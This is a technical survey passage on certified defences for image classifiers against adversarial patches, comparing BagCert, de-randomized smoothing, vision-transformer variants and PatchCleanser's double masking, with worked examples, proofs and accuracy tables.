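Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard both add protection to an existing BagNet. *Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) instead introduces BagCert, a network whose training directly increases the margin required for certification.

BagCert also has small receptive fields, but each position in its grid gives every class a score of either 0 or 1, so a position can support several classes or none. The network adds up the scores and predicts the class with the highest total. Brendel and Bethge had already found that converting BagNet-33's local scores to zeros and ones, with a suitable cut-off, lowered top-5 accuracy by only 3–4 points.

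If a patch at some location can reach R of the scores, in the worst case it sets all R to 0 for the correct class and to 1 for a rival, so they contribute −R to the correct class's lead. The picture is therefore certified if, for every patch location, the scores the patch can't reach give the correct class a lead of more than R over every rival. De-randomized smoothing uses a faster but weaker test, which requires the lead over the whole grid to exceed 2R for the largest R at any location.

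An example from the PatchGuard paper shows how much the location matters. Eleven places in a row vote C, C, W, C, C, W, C, C, W, C, C, where C is correct and W is the same wrong class each time, and a patch can reach any three neighbours. The lead is 8 − 3 = 5, less than the 2 × 3 = 6 that the quicker test requires, so that test fails. But any three neighbours include one W, which the attacker gains nothing by changing. The other eight places always have six correct votes and two wrong ones, a lead of 4, which is more than the three votes the patch controls. The image is therefore safe, with a worst outcome of 6 to 5.

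Checking the locations separately raised certified accuracy by about 3 points for the same network on CIFAR-10, and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. The separate checks take hardly any extra time, because a table of running totals gives the sum over any rectangle of scores in a few operations.

Metzen and Yatsura derive the training loss from the cheaper test. Let m be the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. A patch that reaches R̃ scores defeats the test whenever m ≤ 2R̃. They do not want to fix the patch size in advance, so they treat R̃ as equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum R. For a lead that isn't negative, the chance that the test fails is then

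1 − min(m, 2R)/(2R)

Minimising this loss increases the lead only until it reaches 2R, so training doesn't keep adjusting the network for images that are already safe. In practice, the loss divides the lead by the number of scores and caps it at a margin M. A larger M trains the network to resist larger patches, but it generally lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for training, so the gradients are computed with the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. When the sigmoid itself was used as the final layer, four of five training runs collapsed to chance level.

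BagCert processes CIFAR-10 images at their original size. With a receptive field of 7 pixels, it reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against a 5 × 5 patch, compared with 83.9% and 47.3% for PatchGuard on BagNet-17. Certifying all 10,000 test images took less than a minute on one GPU. The same network also certified at least 40% of the images against 24-pixel rectangles of every shape tested.

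The true robustness is probably higher than the certified robustness, because the certificate assumes that the patch flips every score in the block it can reach. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked their own networks, the patch usually flipped the scores in the middle of the block, but flipping those near the edges was much harder because the patch covers only a small part of each receptive field there. They suggest that interval bound propagation could replace this assumption with tighter limits, though it would need extra passes through the network.

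### Results on ImageNet and the ceiling of clean accuracy

The three defences compare as follows on ImageNet. PatchGuard's clean accuracy is for the 2% setting, since its window size slightly affects clean accuracy.

| | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 76.1% | – | – | – |
| BagNet-17, no defence | 56.5% | – | – | – |
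| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| PatchGuard (BagNet-17) | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 27.8% | 22.7% | 18.0% |

The BagCert row comes from the PatchCleanser paper. Xiang and colleagues got the numbers directly from BagCert's developers, which explains the small difference from the published 22.9%. Metzen and Yatsura reported that BagCert beat all earlier defences on ImageNet, but they compared it with an earlier version of PatchGuard. On the later figures, PatchGuard has higher clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet, and BagCert leads only on CIFAR-10.

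Small receptive fields account for a large part of the lost accuracy. Replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet-17 lowers clean accuracy from 76.1% to 56.5% before any defence is applied, and PatchGuard's masking lowers it by only another two points. Since certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, PatchGuard could certify at most 56.5% of ImageNet images with this network, even with perfect aggregation.

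PatchGuard's certified accuracy is 26.0%, well below that ceiling of 54.6%. This gap is wider than the loss from the small fields, and better aggregation or training might close some of it. But small fields probably contribute to it too. If only a few places in a picture are recognisable on their own, the evidence for the correct class is concentrated there, and the certification test removes up to two windows of it. The number of classes also matters a great deal. On ImageNette, which has ten classes instead of 1,000, BagNet-17 reaches 95.9% without a defence and PatchGuard certifies 86.7% against the same patch.

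Xiang and colleagues timed Clipped BagNet at 12 milliseconds per ImageNet picture, BagCert at 14 and PatchGuard at 44, and they point out that PatchGuard and BagCert can't use more computing time to improve their accuracy. PatchCleanser takes longer but doesn't restrict the network's receptive fields, and its 62.1% certified accuracy against a 2% patch is higher than the clean accuracy of any other defence in the table.

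## How can votes over partial images certify a prediction?

Removing most of a picture before the network processes it limits a patch's effect without changing the network's receptive fields. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, use an ordinary classifier to label many versions of a picture, each showing a different small part, and predict the label with the most votes. A patch can affect only the versions in which some of it is visible, so it cannot change the prediction if the winning label has a large enough lead. The method is now known as de-randomized smoothing.

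### From random pixels to bands

Levine and Feizi started from their earlier defence against an attacker who may change a limited number of pixels anywhere. That defence keeps a few randomly chosen pixels, deletes the rest, and repeats this thousands of times. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, it worked best with 45 pixels visible. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose those pixels, so the defence can only estimate the vote from a sample, and its certificate holds only with high probability.

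It also does badly against patches, certifying at most 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 × 5 patch, because scattered pixels are likely to include part of the patch. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with an 8 × 8 image and a 3 × 3 patch. Four random pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, whereas a 2 × 2 block overlaps it 25% of the time.

De-randomized smoothing therefore keeps one connected region of the image, either a square block or a full-height band. Regions wrap around the image edges, so an image has as many bands as pixel columns and as many blocks as pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 bands or 1,024 blocks, few enough for the network to classify every one, so the vote count is exact and the certificate is deterministic.

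Counting the votes from all partial images, instead of a random sample, also certifies more predictions. With bands and a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, exact counting certified 57.4% of images and sampling certified 50.4%. Sampling certifies fewer because it has to allow for estimation error, and because the standard procedure estimates only the winning class's share of the vote and assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival.

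### How large the lead must be

Suppose the patch is m pixels wide and each band is s pixels wide. The window formula for receptive fields applies with a stride of 1, so the patch overlaps

k = m + s − 1

bands whose votes the attacker may control. In the worst case all k had voted for the winner and now vote for the strongest rival. The winner's total falls by k and the rival's rises by k, so the prediction is safe if

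winner's votes − rival's votes > 2k

A lead of exactly 2k ends in a tie, which is still safe if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner.

For CIFAR-10 with a 5 × 5 patch and bands 4 pixels wide, the patch can affect k = 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands, so the lead must exceed 2k = 16. A vote of 25 to 7 certifies the prediction, because the attacker can reduce it to no less than 17 to 15. A vote of 24 to 8 could become a 16 to 16 tie.

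For blocks, the same argument applies along both axes, so k = (m + s − 1)². With 12 × 12 blocks this is 256, again a quarter of the total. The visible areas are also similar, at 144 pixels for a block and 128 for a band. In Levine and Feizi's validation tests, bands certified 58.1% of images and blocks 56.1%. Bands took 31 seconds to process 5,000 images, while blocks took 851 seconds.

Wider bands show more of the object but expose more votes to the patch:

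| Band width | k for a 5 × 5 patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

At width 11, the certificate needs a lead of at least 30 out of 32 votes, which nearly half the images still have. At width 12, a patch could change k = 16 votes, so even a unanimous vote could end in a tie.

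The defender doesn't have to choose a patch size in advance, because the lead in votes determines the largest patch the prediction can withstand. With bands 4 pixels wide, a unanimous vote is safe against patches up to 12 × 12, or 14% of the picture. Applying PatchGuard's robust masking to these votes can raise certified accuracy slightly, but the mask has to be at least as large as the window the patch can reach.

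A band votes for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, so it may vote for several classes or none. This matters most for handwritten digits, where many bands are completely black. Allowing abstentions and multiple votes raised certified accuracy on digits from 22.2% to 53.2%, but added less than a percentage point on CIFAR-10.

### Accuracy and cost with convolutional networks

On CIFAR-10, the PatchGuard paper lists de-randomized smoothing at 83.9% clean and 56.2% certified accuracy against a 5 × 5 patch. Levine and Feizi's own test gave 83.8% and 57.6%. Both certified accuracies are almost twice what interval bound propagation had achieved. But on handwritten digits, interval bound propagation certified more images, 60.4% compared with 52.4% for de-randomized smoothing.

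The original method did much worse on ImageNet, with 44.4% clean accuracy and 14.0% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture, according to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021). It is also slow, because a 224-pixel-wide picture has 224 bands and each needs its own pass through the network. A batch of 1,024 pictures took 149.5 seconds, compared with 0.67 seconds for an undefended ResNet-50.

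Some of the accuracy was lost in training. Salman and colleagues found that ResNets overfit badly to the partial images, and that stopping training earlier raised ResNet-50 to 51.5% clean and 18.3% certified accuracy. Widening the bands from 19 to 37 pixels in both training and testing increased certified accuracy further, to about 27%.

### Why vision transformers suit partial images

A convolutional network has to process the blank part of each version along with the visible band, but a vision transformer can skip most of it. The transformer divides a 224 × 224 picture into 14 × 14 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each tile into a token, a list of numbers encoding the tile's content and position. A 19-pixel band touches only two or three of the 14 columns of tiles. Salman and colleagues drop the tokens of all completely blank tiles, which leaves 28 or 42 of the 196. The remaining tokens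 keep their locations because the position codes are added before this step, and accuracy hardly changes.

Dropping tokens greatly reduces the computation in each pass. Computation in the fully connected layers is proportional to the number of tokens, and computation in attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, grows with the square of that number. The resulting defence, Smoothed ViT, took 14.0 seconds per 1,024 pictures with ViT-S, a transformer slightly smaller than ResNet-50, compared with 149.5 seconds for ResNet-50 with the same bands.

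Transformers are also more accurate on partial images. With 19-pixel bands, ViT-S certified 31.6% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch, compared with 18.3% for ResNet-50. The gap shrinks to about 6 points when each network uses its best band width. Salman and colleagues attribute the advantage to attention, which connects all the visible tokens in every layer, while a convolutional network has to build up its receptive field gradually across masked pixels. Li, Zhang and Xie still describe the reason as unclear in *ViP*.

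Widening the bands raises clean accuracy on ImageNet and barely changes certified accuracy. The larger ViT-B reached 69.3% clean and 38.3% certified accuracy with 19-pixel bands, and 73.2% and 38.2% with 37-pixel bands. The wider bands raise k from 50 to 68, so the winning class must lead by more than 136 of the 224 votes instead of more than 100, but the network also labels more of the bands correctly.

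Using only every d-th band reduces computation further. The patch then touches at most ⌈(m + s − 1)/d⌉ bands, the same formula as for receptive fields. (The appendix by Salman and colleagues omits the band width from this formula, but their results fit the formula given here.) With d = 10 and 19-pixel bands, a 23-pixel patch and a 32-pixel patch both touch up to five bands, and ViT-B's certified accuracy is 36.9% against either. Classifying 1,024 images this way takes 3.2 seconds, about five times as long as with an undefended ResNet-50.

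Blocks remain worse than bands even with these savings. Salman and colleagues tried several block sizes and spacings on ImageNet, and ViT-B's certified accuracy was up to 5 points lower than with bands.

### Training on incomplete pictures

Later improvements came mostly from teaching the transformer to work with missing tiles. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, 2022) train their version, ECViT, in three stages. The network first receives about 60% of a picture and learns to reconstruct all of it, then receives 30% and reconstructs 60%, and finally receives a single band and reconstructs 30%. It learns to classify the picture at the same time. It reconstructs codes that a separate pretrained network assigns to the tiles, not the raw pixels.

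ECViT also processes several bands in one pass. It divides the image into side-by-side windows, each as wide as a band, and lets tokens exchange information only within their own window. With 37-pixel bands, this reduces the number of passes from 224 to 37.

With ViT-B, ECViT reached 78.6% clean and 41.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch. On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.5% clean and 76.4% certified accuracy against a 4 × 4 patch. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is about 10 points above the 31.9% that Chen and colleagues report for the same transformer without their changes, but only 3.5 points above the 38.2% that Salman and colleagues got from a ViT-B with the same band width. In Chen and colleagues' tests, running all three training stages instead of only the first added about 3 points.

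ViP starts from a masked autoencoder, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of images, and slightly fine-tunes it on bands of images. It also drops the tokens of removed areas. Li, Zhang and Xie report about 2 points more certified accuracy than Smoothed ViT on ImageNet at every patch size they tested, which would put ViP close to ECViT.

| ImageNet, 2% patch | Clean | Certified | Seconds per 1,024 pictures |
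|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, ResNet-50 | 44.4% | 14.0% | 149.5 |
| Retrained ResNet-50, 19-pixel bands | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-S, 19-pixel bands | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 37-pixel bands | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, every tenth 19-pixel band | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |
| ECViT-B, 37-pixel bands | 78.6% | 41.7% | 40.5 |

ECViT's time includes preparing the pictures, which Salman and colleagues left out, so it is not comparable with the other times.

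### Using the position of the corrupted votes

The 2k rule assumes that every vote the patch touches originally went to the winner. BagCert and PatchGuard instead check each patch position separately, and certify an image only if every position is safe. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image gets 21 votes for the correct class and 11 for a rival, with k = 8. If the patch touches eight correct votes, the attacker can change the result to 13 to 19. If it touches eight rival votes, the correct class still wins 21 to 11.

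*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduced MajorCert, which can certify some images like this one. MajorCert runs three voting classifiers, one on columns, one on rows and one on blocks, and predicts the label that most of them choose.

MajorCert first applies the 2k rule to each classifier, and certifies the image if at least two of the three pass with the same label. If not, it goes through the patch positions one at a time:

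1. For each classifier, it lists the labels that a patch at this position could produce. A rival is on the list if its untouched votes plus all the touched ones could beat the untouched votes of the current label.
2. It forms every combination of one possible label per classifier.
3. It checks that the original label wins the majority vote in every combination.

The image is certified if this check succeeds at every position. For example, suppose the row vote is always safe, the column vote can flip only when the patch is on the left, and the block vote can flip only when the patch is on the right. Two of the three classifiers fail the 2k rule, so the first test fails. But one patch can't be on both sides, so at least two classifiers give the correct label wherever it is.

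On CIFAR-10, MajorCert reached 88.1% clean and 57.8% certified accuracy against a 5 × 5 patch, compared with 84.2% and 57.1% for de-randomized smoothing in the same experiment. Against a 2 × 2 patch it certified 71.1%, compared with 69.6%. Zhou and colleagues describe the average gain in certified accuracy as 11 times PatchGuard's, but that is a gain of about 1 point compared with only about 0.1. Clean accuracy improved more, by almost 4 points. MajorCert's three classifiers need 32 + 32 + 1,024 = 1,088 passes per image, whereas columns alone need 32.

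Careful accounting of the votes has a bigger effect when a system returns several labels, as a product search does. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called CostCert, which certifies that the right label stays among the k labels with the most votes. In the paper's example, 17 partial images give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "dog" and 4 to "cat", and the patch touches three of the panda votes, leaving 6 secure. Older tests compare "panda" with each rival separately, so they count the attacker's three votes once for "dog" and again for "cat". Both rivals reach 7, and "panda" appears to drop to third place. But the attacker can use each vote only once and would need four to raise both rivals to 6, so "panda" stays in the top two.

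Against a 96 × 96 patch, CostCert kept up to 57.3% certified accuracy for lists of several labels, while PatchGuard's fell to zero. PatchCleanser is more accurate than these voting defences when only the first label counts, but it can't certify such lists because its proof requires the model to predict the correct label on every masked image.

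## How does double masking certify any classifier?

Small receptive fields and votes over bands both show the network only a little of the picture at a time, which lowers accuracy. PatchCleanser (Xiang et al., USENIX Security 2022) instead blanks out one or two squares of the picture, gives the rest to an ordinary classifier, and repeats this with the squares in different places. It uses only the classifier's label for each masked picture, so the same algorithm and proof apply to a convolutional network, a transformer or any other model.

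### Why one round of masks is not enough

If the masks are large enough and close enough together, at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it lies. Under that mask the picture contains nothing from the attacker, and a good classifier will usually label it correctly. But the defender can't tell from the labels alone which mask that is. Xiang and Mittal, in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of a dog photograph whose masked versions get the labels "dog", "cat" and "fox".

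A majority vote fails because very few of the masked pictures are clean. PatchCleanser uses 36 masks on ImageNet, and a 32 × 32 patch lies entirely inside one, two or four of them, depending on its position. At least 32 of the 36 masked pictures therefore still show part of the patch, and the attacker may be able to give them all the same wrong label. Choosing the label that stands out also fails, since the attacker can design the patch so that several labels stand out. An earlier defence, Minority Reports, uses disagreement among the labels to raise an alarm, but recovering the right label takes more information.

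PatchCleanser gets that information by adding a second mask to each masked picture. If the first mask already hides the patch, the second masks all fall on a clean picture, and the labels should all agree. If the first mask leaves some of the patch visible, one of the second masks will hide it, and the right label will appear among the wrong ones.

### The algorithm and its three exits

Call the undefended classifier F and the set of masks M. PatchCleanser then works as follows:

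1. Run F on the picture under each mask in M. If all the labels are the same, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most frequent label, the majority. Every mask that gave a different label is a disagreer. For each disagreer, leave its mask in place, add each mask from M in turn, and run F on the resulting two-mask pictures. If their labels are all the same, return the disagreer's label. If not, discard the disagreer and try the next one.
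3. If no disagreer passes this test, return the majority label.

The algorithm therefore returns the label all the first masks agree on, the label from a disagreeing mask whose two-mask labels all agree, or the majority label. The second masks include the disagreeing mask itself, which hides nothing new when applied again, so if the two-mask labels all agree, they match that mask's original label.

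On an unattacked picture, the first-round masks usually all give the same label. The majority exit helps when one mask happens to hide a small object. That mask gives a wrong label, but adding second masks to it usually gives a mixture of labels, so the algorithm discards the wrong label and returns the majority label, which is still right. PatchCleanser always returns a label and never runs F on the unmasked picture.

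### A clean and an attacked picture by hand

In a toy example, the image is a row of six pixels and the patch covers two neighbouring pixels. Each mask also covers two pixels: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 or 5–6. Every pixel holds some points for one label. The classifier adds up the points in the visible pixels and outputs the label with the highest total.

In the clean picture, each pixel holds one point for "dog". Each mask leaves four points for "dog" and none for anything else, so all five labels agree and the algorithm returns "dog".

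Now an attacker puts a patch on pixels 4 and 5, with 20 points for "fox" in pixel 4 and 10 for "cat" in pixel 5. The undefended classifier outputs "fox". The first round of masking gives:

| Mask | Points still visible | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | fox 20, cat 10, dog 2 | fox |
| 2–3 | fox 20, cat 10, dog 2 | fox |
| 3–4 | cat 10, dog 3 | cat |
| 4–5 | dog 4 | dog |
| 5–6 | fox 20, dog 3 | fox |

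The majority label is "fox", and the disagreeing labels are "cat" and "dog". The algorithm tests "cat" by keeping mask 3–4 in place. Adding mask 1–2 leaves the 10 cat points visible, so the label is "cat" again. But adding mask 4–5 hides the rest of the patch, and the label changes to "dog". Because the second masks give different labels, the algorithm discards "cat".

It then tests "dog" by keeping mask 4–5 in place. This mask hides the whole patch, and any second mask leaves at least two dog points and no others. All five labels are "dog", so the algorithm returns "dog", although four of the five first-round labels were wrong.

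### Covering and two-mask correctness

The guarantee needs two conditions. One is that M is a covering mask set, meaning that every allowed patch lies wholly inside at least one mask. Write a mask a as a grid of zeros and ones, with 0 where it hides the picture, just as a patch region r has 0 inside the patch. M covers the set of regions R if, for every r in R, there is a mask a in M with

a[i, j] ≤ r[i, j] at every pixel (i, j)

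so that a is 0 wherever r is.

The other condition is two-mask correctness. The classifier has it for a clean picture x with true label y if

F(x ⊙ a ⊙ b) = y for all masks a and b in M

where a and b may be the same mask, so the condition includes correctness under every single mask.

Whether M covers R depends only on geometry, so the defender can establish it once for all pictures. Two-mask correctness depends on the picture and the classifier, and the certification procedure checks it by running F on every two-mask version of a clean, labelled picture. Xiang and colleagues prove that if M covers R and F has two-mask correctness on x, then PatchCleanser returns y for every attacked picture x′ in P(x).

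### The proof

A patched picture x′ differs from x only inside the patch. If a mask a covers the patch, then x′ ⊙ a = x ⊙ a, because the mask blanks out everything the attacker changed. The same holds if a second mask hides more of the picture. So whenever at least one of the masks in use covers the patch, F receives exactly the same input as it would from the clean picture, and two-mask correctness says that its label is y. Three claims follow:

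- **At least one first-round label is correct.** M contains a mask that covers the patch, and F is correct under that mask alone.
- **Each disagreer's second round contains at least one correct label.** Whatever the disagreer's own mask is, one of the second masks covers the patch.
- **If the disagreer's mask covers the patch, all its second-round labels are correct.** Every second mask then falls on a clean picture.

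Three lemmas use these claims to show that none of the exits can return a wrong label.

*Agreement.* To return a wrong label here, all the first-round labels would have to be wrong. At least one of them is correct.

In the trusted-disagreer case, the algorithm returns a wrong label only if all of a disagreer's second-round labels are that wrong label. This cannot happen because at least one of them is correct.

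*Majority.* To return a wrong label here, the majority has to be wrong. The mask that covers the patch gives y, so it is a disagreer, and its second-round labels are all y. The algorithm would therefore have returned y as a trusted disagreer before reaching the majority exit. (The printed proof names the majority exit at this step, where it needs the trusted-disagreer exit.)

PatchCleanser always returns a label, and no exit can return a wrong one, so it returns y. The proof doesn't depend on what the patch contains or what the attacker knows, so it also holds for a patch designed around these particular masks and weights.

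In the row of six pixels, the picture with one dog point in each pixel has two-mask correctness, because any two masks leave at least two dog points visible. Two-mask correctness fails for a picture with two dog points in pixel 1, two in pixel 6, one cat point in pixel 3 and no points elsewhere. The classifier outputs "dog" under any one mask, but masks 1–2 and 5–6 together leave only the cat point visible.

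An attacker can exploit this by putting a patch with 10 cat points on pixels 1 and 2. The classifier then predicts "dog" under mask 1–2, which hides the patch, and "cat" under the other four masks. When the algorithm tests the disagreeing prediction "dog", adding mask 5–6 changes it to "cat", so the algorithm discards the right answer and returns the majority prediction, "cat". The attack works even though the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each mask alone.

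Two-mask correctness is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The attack above works only if the patch also makes the classifier mislabel the other masked pictures, and a real classifier may resist that. The certification procedure therefore marks a picture that fails the check only as possibly vulnerable. The check also has to use the clean picture. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that if a patch on a certified picture changes the undefended classifier's label, the patched picture always fails the same check.

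### Building the mask set

The defender chooses two numbers: the largest patch to defend against, and how many masks to use. Consider a row of n pixels, a patch p pixels long and k masks. The patch has n − p + 1 possible positions, so if the masks share them equally, each has to cover

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉

neighbouring positions. To cover s positions, a mask needs to be as long as the patch plus the s − 1 pixels the patch can move, which gives a length of

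m = p + s − 1

The masks start at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, and the last one starts at n − m so that it ends at the edge. No gaps remain, because the first position that one mask misses is the first that the next mask covers.

For the row of six pixels with p = 2 and k = 5, the formulas give s = 1 and m = 2, which produce the five masks in the example. With k = 3 they give s = 2 and m = 3, so the masks are 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6. These also cover every patch, but masks 1–3 and 4–6 together hide the whole row, so two-mask correctness would require the classifier to classify a blank picture correctly. Using fewer masks makes the check harder to pass because each mask has to be larger.

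For pictures, the defender applies the formulas to each axis separately. A 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 picture with six masks along each axis gives

s = ⌈(224 − 32 + 1)/6⌉ = ⌈32.17⌉ = 33

m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64

The 36 masks are therefore 64 × 64 squares that start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis. Each covers 33 × 33 = 1,089 of the 37,249 possible patch positions.

Certifying one picture requires 666 runs of the classifier. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that the order of two masks makes no difference, so 36 masks form 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs, and pairing each mask with itself adds 36 single masks. Using a 32 × 32 mask at every possible position would instead require about 694 million runs. The drawback of using only 36 masks is that each has four times the area of the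 patch and hides 8% of the picture, so two can hide 16%.

The theorem holds for any covering set, so defending against other shapes or several patches only requires a different set of masks. But a patch larger than the defender allowed for may not fit inside any mask, and then the proof no longer applies.

### The 2022 results

Xiang and colleagues used PatchCleanser with three different networks: the convolutional ResNetV2-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and ResMLP-S24, which mixes information between tiles with fully connected layers instead of attention. All three had extra training on images with two random squares blanked out. The clean accuracies with the defence are for patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

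| | ResNet | ViT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean, no defence | 82.3% | 84.8% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet, clean, with PatchCleanser | 81.6% | 83.9% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet, certified, 1% patch | 58.4% | 66.4% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet, certified, 2% patch | 53.0% | 62.1% | 53.8% |
| ImageNet, certified, 3% patch | 50.0% | 59.0% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean, with PatchCleanser | 97.8% | 98.7% | 97.0% |
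| CIFAR-10, certified, 2.4% patch | 78.8% | 89.1% | 78.0% |

PatchCleanser lowers ImageNet clean accuracy by less than one point for every network. Certified accuracy is about 22 points lower than clean accuracy for the ViT, and 26 to 29 points lower for the other two networks. The gap consists of images that the defence labels correctly when nobody attacks, but for which at least one pair of masks makes the classifier wrong. Xiang and colleagues attribute the ViT's lead to vision transformers being more robust to missing pixels.

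Among the earlier defences in the paper's comparison, PatchGuard did best, certifying 26.0% of ImageNet pictures against the 2% patch. That comparison leaves out the voting defences built on vision transformers, but PatchCleanser with the ViT also beats one of the best of them, ECViT, by 20 points in certified accuracy and 5 points in clean accuracy. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which builds on double masking to defend classifiers that give a picture several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for classifiers that give only one.

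A high clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a high certified accuracy, as three further datasets show:

| | Clean, ViT | Certified, ViT | Certified, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flower), 2% patch | 99.6% | 98.0% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small pictures), 2.4% patch | 92.7% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 2.4% patch | 97.8% | 71.7% | 65.3% |

The ViT recognises house numbers almost as well as flowers, but its certified accuracy is 26 points lower on house numbers. This is probably because hiding one stroke can turn an 8 into a 3, while a flower is still recognisable from its remaining petals. Saxena and colleagues paired PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet-50 that was 99.2% accurate on German road signs, but they could certify only 4.8% of the signs, because a single mask can hide the symbol in the middle. The theorem holds for any classifier,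 but the number of pictures it certifies depends on how accurately the classifier labels masked pictures.

### Larger patches

Xiang and colleagues also tested the ViT against much larger patches on ImageNet, keeping the number of masks at 36. The formulas then give larger masks, and the classifier has to recognise pictures with much more missing:

| Patch | Mask | Picture hidden by two masks, at most | Certified accuracy |
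|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64 × 64 | 90 × 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 130 × 130 | 65% | 20.5% |

A 112 × 112 patch covers a quarter of the picture. For about one ImageNet picture in five, the ViT gives the right label out of 1,000 under every pair of masks, including pairs that hide almost two thirds of the picture. Clean accuracy at this patch size is still above 80%. With a 192 × 192 patch, a single mask must hide 77% of the picture, and even clean accuracy falls to 0.1%, the same as random guessing.

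De-randomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet, by comparison, certify nothing once the patch is 96 pixels wide. In de-randomized smoothing with 19-pixel bands, a patch that wide touches 114 of the 224 bands, so the attacker controls more than half the votes.

### How close the certificate comes to real attacks

Certified accuracy can be computed without running an attack, and the code that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published contains none. They ran attacks separately, on 1,000 random images from each dataset, to see how far certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, is from accuracy under actual attacks. Their code earned every badge in the conference's artifact evaluation, including the one for reproduced results.

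The attacks optimized each patch to fool the undefended ViT. On ImageNet, a weaker attack with 100 optimization steps at one random location reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 1.7%, and a stronger one with 200 steps at ten locations reduced it to 0%. PatchCleanser's accuracy was 77.2% under the weaker attack and 69.9% under the stronger one, and its certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 96.4% under the weaker attack and 93.7% under the stronger one, and its certified accuracy was 90.2%.

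The accuracy under the worst possible patch is therefore between 63.6% and 69.9% on these ImageNet pictures. It may well be below 69.9%, because these attacks targeted the ViT rather than double masking.

### A later claim that one round is enough

The number of classifier runs in double masking can grow with the square of the number of masks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masking and reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against the 2% patch, 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser with the same type of ViT.

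CertMask places its masks so that each patch position lies inside a chosen number c of them. If the classifier gives every masked image the same label, CertMask returns that label. If the labels differ and one appears exactly c times, it returns that one, on the reasoning that the classifier is right on all c images where the mask hides the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

The paper's theorems establish how many masks are needed to cover each patch position c times. They don't prove that this voting rule returns the right label against an attacker who knows it, and the row of six pixels shows how it can fail. Each patch position there lies inside exactly one mask, so c = 1. Suppose the attacker again puts 20 fox points in pixel 4 but leaves pixel 5 empty. Masks 3–4 and 4–5 both give "dog", and the other three give "fox". No label appears exactly once, so the rule returns the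 majority label, "fox".

PatchCleanser returns "dog" for the same picture because both disagreers pass the second round. The picture also has two-mask correctness, meaning the classifier labels it correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, so the error comes entirely from the voting rule. Until someone proves the rule secure for the pictures it certifies, the 75.5% is not a certified accuracy in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

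Xiang and colleagues have their own faster variant, which compares masks that lead to different labels in pairs and eliminates one from each pair. Its computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, and two-mask correctness guarantees its answer too, because a mask that hides the patch is never eliminated. It still relies on second masks to decide which mask to eliminate.

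## What determines the accuracy and cost of double masking?

With the usual 36 masks, double masking certifies a picture only if the classifier labels all 666 masked versions of it correctly. If the classifier mislabeled one in a thousand masked pictures at random, only 0.999⁶⁶⁶ ≈ 51% of pictures would be certified. Real errors cluster on a minority of difficult pictures, so the loss is smaller, but certified accuracy still depends on the worst masks.

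### Which pictures fail

Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser generally certifies pictures of large objects more often than pictures of small ones, which a mask can hide completely. Its success also varies by class. With a vision transformer (ViT), it certified every test picture of some ImageNet classes, such as hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of Appenzellers (a Swiss dog breed) and 4% of screens. ImageNet has separate classes for similar Swiss dogs and for monitors, so the masks probably hide the details that distinguish these classes.

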